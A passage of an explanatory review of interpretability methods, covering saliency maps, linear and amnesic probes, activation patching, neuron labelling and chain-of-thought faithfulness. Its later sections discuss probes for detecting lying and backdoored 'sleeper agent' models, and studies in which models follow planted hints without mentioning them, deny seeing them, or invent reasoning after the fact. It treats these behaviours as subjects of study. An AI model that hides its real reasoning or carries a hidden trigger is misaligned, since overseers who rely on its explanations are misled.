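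Attention masking doesn't settle which method is best either. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout have the same deletion score. Grad-CAM has a slightly higher insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621, while Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead if only the first 30 percent of the deletions count. These gaps are well within the margins of error. Grad-CAM's lead over the random order exceeds the margins of error, but it largely disappears when the maps for the three classes are averaged into one, which raises its deletion score to 0.475. A fair comparison therefore has to separate class-specific maps from maps that show only what the network attends to in general.

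The study covers one network, which classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one. They are right about faithfulness, but they leave open whether the methods would rank in the same order for a stronger network.

### Finding a planted signal

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from tasks where researchers plant the signal themselves, so they know what the map should highlight. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, was added and another to identify the digit, and both were 99 percent accurate. In their examples, gradient maps and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both networks received the same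 images, so an edge detector could not have produced this difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair determined the correct label. After training, the maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. Maps of a network with random weights highlighted both, as did maps of a network trained to recognize objects but not to do this task.

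These results show that even guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network relies on. But the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not report how often the maps were right. The network for the photographs was only about 77 percent accurate, so for some pairs it may have relied on something other than the intended object. The tasks were also an easy test of the maps, because the relevant object and the distraction were in different places. A map would show a bright spot in the same place whether the network relied on an object's colour or its shape.

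Looking for an unknown shortcut is harder. Yona and Greenfeld knew which objects to compare, but a hospital may not suspect that its network uses a watermark. If a map highlights the watermark, the hospital can cover it, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The hospital learns much less if the map doesn't highlight it, because the watermark may be one of two clues that are each sufficient, like the inputs to min(x1 + x2, 1), and a gradient map will then show neither of them.

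## Does a linear probe show what the network uses?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from a language model's activations whether a verb is in the past tense, its accuracy shows that tense is decodable, meaning that the activations contain that information. It doesn't show that the model uses tense to produce its output.

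### How a probe works

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the list of activations, A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Ah + b gives one score for each possible value of the property. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score) for each value by the sum over all values. If "past" scores 2 and "present" scores 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

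To train the probe, researchers run the network on inputs whose property they already know and record the activations. They adjust A and b to minimize the average of −log p(correct value), keeping the network's weights fixed. They then test the probe on new inputs.

Suppose a network's activation is (z, z) and its output is the first number, where z is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads z from the second number and is always right. But if we change the second number from 1 to −1, the probe's answer flips and the network's output stays the same. A probe with weights (1, 0) is also always right, and it reads the number the network outputs. Because the two numbers are equal for every normal input, both probes have the same accuracy, and we can only tell which one reads the number the network uses by changing one number without the other.

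### Could the probe have learned the property by itself?

A probe's success may not even show that the network encodes a property, because a powerful probe may learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

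A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing the network's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

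*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Researchers can choose a control that better fits their problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation into another run of a model will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis.

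Controls like these help show that the information comes from the activations. Another check is to probe a network with random weights as a null model. But a probe can pass all these checks and still read a number that the network ignores, like the second number in the example.

### Properties that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then trained probes to read tense off the networks' activations for other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.9 percent when the network's training sentences varied in tense and 50 percent for guessing.

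Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The networks started with embeddings already trained on other text. In a related comparison, starting with random embeddings instead lowered a probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. The control was not perfect, because the automatic method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with standard labels only about 89 percent of the time. The control probably included some present-tense sentences, but a few of them seem unlikely to have made the two probes almost equally accurate.

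Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a network uses a property. Researchers remove the property from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If w is the list of weights of a probe for a property with two values, they replace h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which removes everything that this probe reads. In the example, removing what the probe with weights (0, 1) reads turns (z, z) into (z, 0), and the output doesn't change. But a probe with weights (½, ½) is just as accurate, and removing what it reads gives (0, 0), which does change the output. The result of a single removal can therefore depend on which of several equally good probes the training happens to find.

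Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, avoid this problem by repeatedly training a probe and removing what it reads, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value. In the example, the second round finds z in the first number and removes it there too. They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

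In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal. The table shows the results for six grammatical properties. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
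| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read the start and end of phrases fairly well, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random also destroyed most of BERT's accuracy.

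Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task. Six properties are too few to establish this in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a decodable property can be unimportant at a given layer. BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. They also mattered slightly when the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its original training. In that setting, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

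If the output stays the same after a property is removed, that doesn't prove the property was unused, either. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have a redundant copy of the property or another route to the same result. The removal can also be incomplete or erase other properties.

### Counting squares

A network can also depend on activations from which a probe can decode very little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image and provides the final answer. Each image contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, which the network counted without error.

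The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. In one test, the first image showed objects A and B, and the second showed only A. They copied A's token from the first run into the second. Doing this in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. The same copy had no effect in the last layers.

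The probe results were almost the opposite. Probes read the total count from the object tokens poorly in the middle layers, but with more than 90 percent accuracy in the last layers. The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers pass information from the objects to the CLS token, and that this transfer is over by the last layers. The count is still in the objects' tokens then, but the network no longer uses it, as with the second number in the example. Patching the CLS token too early may fail because later layers keep adding information to it. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary.

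The low probe scores in the middle layers are the weaker part of the evidence. The probes had to pick one of ten counts after training on only 750 images, while the copied token may carry cruder information, such as that other objects are present. This reading fits a further test in which the first image had three objects and the second had one. Copying the shared object's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The researchers saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one network.

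A linear probe may fail because it was trained to detect the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When researchers instead trained probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The two sets of labels match on black's turns but are reversed on white's, and a single weighted sum can't easily switch between them.

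The network may also hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on a division task and replaced its usual linear last step with a nonlinear one. The network was about 95 percent accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20 percent accurate. They argue that this is unusual because the parts of a standard transformer mostly read one another's results through linear steps. Whatever passes through such a step must be linearly readable, so a linear probe is a sensible tool for finding it. But a probe may also read information that no later step uses.

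Larger models also show mismatches between what probes can read and what the network uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that can interpret and generate images, on written tasks such as following movement instructions on a grid. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions there did not affect spatial tasks selectively. Weakening a single direction from the image-generation pathway reduced accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on logic tasks in BAGEL, and by 8.0 points more in Janus-Pro.

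### A truth probe under the microscope

Safety researchers want to use probes to detect when a language model is lying. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed such a probe for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scores the true one higher 98 percent of the time.

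To see what the probe was reading, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If feature i has activation f(i) and direction d(i), the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f(i) · (w·d(i))

One ranking of the features used the size of w·d(i), which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small share.

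The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

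In another of the study's experiments, removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers. This suggests that the model does use what the probe found, although the study's title suggests otherwise. The table compares this result with removing sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
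| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The second row explains much of the discrepancy. A feature's contribution to the probe's score depends on its activation as well as its direction. A feature with w·d(i) = 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with w·d(i) = 0.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 1. Selecting features by their contribution flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. So the study gives good evidence against judging features by the probe's weights alone, but it doesn't show that the probe as a whole detected information the model didn't use. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge both points. They studied mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

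When the researchers removed 16 shared features, the model answered "False" more often but didn't become more honest, which is a narrower effect than the term "truth probe" implies. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

### Does intervention close the gap?

If a probe can't show what a network uses, the obvious remedy is to change the activations and watch the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can mislead too. Their concern is subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation, often a single direction, from one run to another. If v is a direction of length 1, h the original activation and h′ the activation from the other run, the patched activation is

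h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (Makelov et al., 2023) describes a network that turns the input x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals x. The paper calls the first number disconnected because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. It calls the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third number carries the input to the output.

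Let x be 1 in one run and 5 in the other. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But we can also patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. This patch uses variation in a number that the network ignores to change one that is always 0 in normal runs. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the network carries x in the first two numbers.

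Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an older language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over milk, the sentence should end with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one of the layers to carry the order of the names. The score in the table is the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its result.

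| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, which processes each token separately, the learned direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer's activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Many such parts are possible because the next step compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, ignoring at least three quarters of the dimensions. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream direction faithful, partly because it fits earlier findings about the name task.

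Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They test the small network's third number, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, by removing its disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which can't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction would fail the test.

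This calculation leaves the remaining part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The mixed direction also passes, because only one line in this network affects the output and both directions lead to it. The test can't separate them with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the activations would swap the directions' roles.

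Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 result. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the percentage score can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the score is about 50 percent although the probability has barely changed. That criticism of the score is fair, but GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7 percent would bring typical odds down to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect even if the model still chooses the right name.

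The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues think a direction that changes the output reveals a fact about the network's structure, even if part of it is disconnected. Makelov and colleagues want to know which path the network normally uses. Both can be right about the MLP layer. The network responds to the patch, but the result for the whole layer suggests this response plays little part in how the network normally chooses a name.

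In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the small network, patching along (0, 0, 1) raises the output by 4, and so does patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for the whole activation.

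A common method for training such directions keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find parts of the activation whose effects are normally offset by other parts, and to leave those other parts unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on movie reviews with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Just before the output, patching along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. In that comparison, even Makelov and colleagues' success case is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7 percent for the direction and 123.6 percent for the whole activation.

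### What a probe is good for

Some questions depend only on whether information can be decoded from the activations. Suppose a hospital wants to share a network's activations with a company without revealing the patients' sex. If a probe can read sex from the activations, the company can too, whether or not the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues count audits for such leaks among the proper uses of probes. They also recommend probes for comparing layers and for finding properties worth testing with interventions.

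Probes are also useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others with "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average activation for the answer "no" from that for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, although the researchers had used no triggers or harmful behaviour to find it. They think it worked because the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would separate them. The result supports using the direction to detect triggered inputs, but not the claim that the model uses a representation of danger before it acts.

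An alarm of this kind still needs testing on the inputs it will receive in use. In the network that stores z twice, the probe that reads the second number works only when the two numbers match. If an unusual input produces the activation (1, −1), the probe will indicate the present tense while the network uses the past tense.

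## What is lost when a mechanism is described in words?

With a probe, researchers choose a property, such as tense, and look for it in the network's activations. They also work in the opposite direction, picking a single neuron or feature and looking for words that describe it, such as "days of the week". Language models can also describe themselves, by writing out how they supposedly reached an answer. Both kinds of description are easy to read but leave out nearly everything the network computes.

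### How a neuron gets its label

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automatic method for labelling neurons. GPT-4 read the text excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short label. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activations, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. OpenAI labelled about 300,000 neurons this way, and more than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8.

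Newer studies usually label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, but the method is similar. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model is given up to ten of the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. The model is then given the label and ten shuffled excerpts, five that activate the feature and five random ones, and has to tell the two kinds apart. Its accuracy is the label's score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also uses the ten sentences that activate a feature most strongly, and reports that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in scores. A score of 0.9 may therefore not mean the same thing in different studies.

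The passages that activate a feature most strongly can be quite unlike the others that activate it. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 passages. The 20 strongest activations include 19 on recipes, so a language model labels the feature "cooking recipes". Most of the remaining 980 passages are other kinds of instructions, such as how to assemble furniture or install software.

| Activations | Passages | Recipes among them |
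|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Rest of the strongest quarter | 230 | 131 |
| Second quarter | 250 | 80 |
| Third quarter | 250 | 50 |
| Weakest quarter | 250 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 |

The label fits 95 percent of the strongest 20 activations but only 30 percent of all activations. If the five positive excerpts in the scoring test also come from the strongest 20, the label will still score about 97 percent, since recipes are rare among random passages. Weak activations usually affect the output less, but even when passages are weighted by strength, recipes account for only about 43 percent of the total if the average strengths in the first five rows are 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1.

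Someone looking for recipes in the collection can safely start with the feature's strongest activations. But a developer who switches the feature off to stop a model from giving recipes would probably also disturb its furniture instructions, which the label gives no reason to expect. The developer could have seen this risk in a broader sample of activations. *DECODE* (2026) sorts each feature's activations into four groups by strength and takes five examples from each. Here, such a sample would contain about 6 recipes among its 20 examples.

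### One neuron in several datasets

A label also depends on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who searched only one of these datasets would have found a clear and apparently well-supported label.

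Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets that strongly activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted sum of all the neurons. A readable pattern is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that particular neuron for anything.

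Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest cluster differs between datasets. Some meanings may still hold across datasets. In 27.0 percent of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. The same was true of 22.7 percent of pairs in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4 percent showed a steady trend in both.

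### Testing a label on new text

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests OpenAI's labels as predictions of which texts activate a neuron. Precision is the share of texts matching the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that match the label. If the collection in the recipe example contains 500 recipes, the label "cooking recipes" has a precision of 300/500 = 0.6 and a recall of 300/1,000 = 0.3.

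Researchers tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. A language model wrote sentences containing words that matched each label, and the researchers searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate on the new test. Counting any activation above zero makes the recall figure somewhat harsh, since a label may be meant only for strong activations, but it does not explain the precision figure.

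Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If one random excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5 percent, so the test almost never exposes the mistake. Testing the label on both years would show that it is wrong half the time.

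The researchers also tested whether the labels point to neurons that the network uses. For example, GPT-2 should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers took neurons with suitable labels and replaced their activations with those from a run about the year 2000, which should change the answer to 2001 if the network uses those neurons. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. No single neuron was enough to change the behaviour on any task, so a label can be right about what activates a neuron even if changing that neuron does nothing. But choosing neurons by label also failed to find useful groups of them, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to edit a model.

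Part of the trouble is vague wording. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Huang and colleagues think a programming language may be a better medium for explanations. For example, researchers could run the translations of the Breakout network and compare every move with the network's, which they can't do with a phrase.

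Features from sparse autoencoders seem easier to label than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found them much more interpretable. A feature can still fail despite a high label score. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with label scores above 0.9 that did not respond to any of the new passages meant to activate them. For three of these, the way the test passages began may explain this. The study also found features with low scores that looked perfectly interpretable, so scores can also be too low.

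Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the inputs that activate the feature. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of what activates a feature from those of what it contributes to the model's output. It treats both as hypotheses and recommends testing them on text that matches the label and on text that nearly matches it.

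### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used networks with random weights as a null model, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on randomized copies of them. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored each label by judging whether the words marked in an excerpt were the ones that activated the feature.

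In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, but the gap was wider in smaller models. In a further control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers at the input, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features arise because even a random network processes the same word consistently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "however", and a language model can label it correctly.

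Such a label describes the feature accurately. It misleads only readers who conclude that the network must have learned the concept during training. To look for a difference that the scores don't show, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across different words. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and grows as the activation spreads over more words. It rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random networks. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained network. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing there.

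### Reasoning, or the word "wait"

The same doubt arises in trained networks when a label names a complex ability such as reasoning. Researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature may respond only to those phrases.

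Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, depending on the combination. Where the figure was 45 percent, 23 features responded strongly, 6 moderately and 16 weakly.

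Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded. It had up to ten rounds to produce ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that barely did. It found both kinds for every feature, so none met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is demanding, because a feature that fails it may still detect most reasoning, and the test doesn't measure how often a feature would be wrong on normal text. But the counterexamples do rule out taking the label "reasoning" literally. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning may be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues in a single one.

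One proposed reason autoencoders might favour cues is that training penalizes large feature values. In a simplified setting, this penalty lowers every value by a fixed amount and sets values smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1, a recurring word that adds 1 in a single direction keeps a value of 0.9. A varied pattern of the same overall size, spread evenly over 100 directions, adds only 0.1 in each, so all 100 values become zero and the pattern is lost, even if the network depends on it.

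### Asking the model

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a practice called chain of thought. These steps can misdescribe how the model reached the answer, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it used the school method for its sums, so readers who take them for a record may be misled.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and three co-authors gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. They reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. In other versions, the prompt suggested an answer outright. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks.

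Later tests mostly plant a hint, such as "the answer is C", and count how often a model that follows the hint mentions it. Suppose a model chooses C on 20 of 100 questions without the hint and on 60 with it. If it mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 answers that changed, the rate is 25 percent. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured about that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both of which had special training in reasoning. In another study from that year, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, against 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test.

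*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which a model not only left out a hint it had used but wrote that it saw none in the question. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unmentioned biases and illogical shortcuts in models' responses to ordinary questions, although less often in models trained to reason.

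*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check option C first and find a calculation that does support it. The written calculation would then be incomplete but true. Looking inside the model can distinguish this case from one where the calculation is made up. Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", where the model's activations showed it working backwards from 4 to invent a convenient intermediate value. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the 40 changed answers in the example might have changed without any hint.

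A test from September 2026 avoids hints altogether. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from the picture in each of 5,307 examples, which paired pictures with questions or with statements to judge. Eight openly available models answered each example with both versions of the picture. The researchers measured the change in a model's answer as

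½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the change is 0.3. An explanation that tracks what matters should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large change.

The explanations identified the important objects unreliably. They omitted some objects whose removal changed the answer a great deal and mentioned others that hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer tracked the important objects better than chains of thought written before it, possibly because a model describing a picture step by step mentions many objects whether or not they matter. The measurements are also noisy, since the edit and its description were correct in 87.9 percent of the 141 examples checked.

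A simpler score in the study counts a failure only when removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation omits that object. If removing objects changes 50 answers out of 1,000 and the explanations mention none of those objects, the model still scores 95 percent. The study therefore also reports how often explanations mention the object when the answer changes.

### Why the text and the computation can differ

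Barez and colleagues accept a chain of thought that idealizes the model's reasoning and omits some internal operations, if it meets four conditions. The written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must include every important cause, and the steps must follow proper standards of reasoning. The last condition is an odd test of faithfulness, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning, and they concede that it isn't strictly necessary.

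Barez and colleagues argue that current models will often fail to meet these conditions because a transformer runs many processes at once, while a text can describe only one at a time. Several processes may also lead to the same result. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer and calculate it in parallel. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, it still answered 12. The argument is strongest for short problems like this one, which a model can solve without writing out any steps. Barez and colleagues note that much of the evidence comes from small models.

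Researchers rely on these texts anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them. In 21.7 percent, the method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes such a claim test it and report the result.

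### When the task needs the written steps

On harder problems, a model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back to reach the answer. Supporters of this view say that the text is then part of the computation rather than a description of it. A reader can test this by changing a step. Suppose a model is working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres and has written that the third side is 13. If someone changes the 13 to 14 and the model answers 31 instead of 30, it was using the written number. If it still answers 30, it may have worked out the answer another way, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

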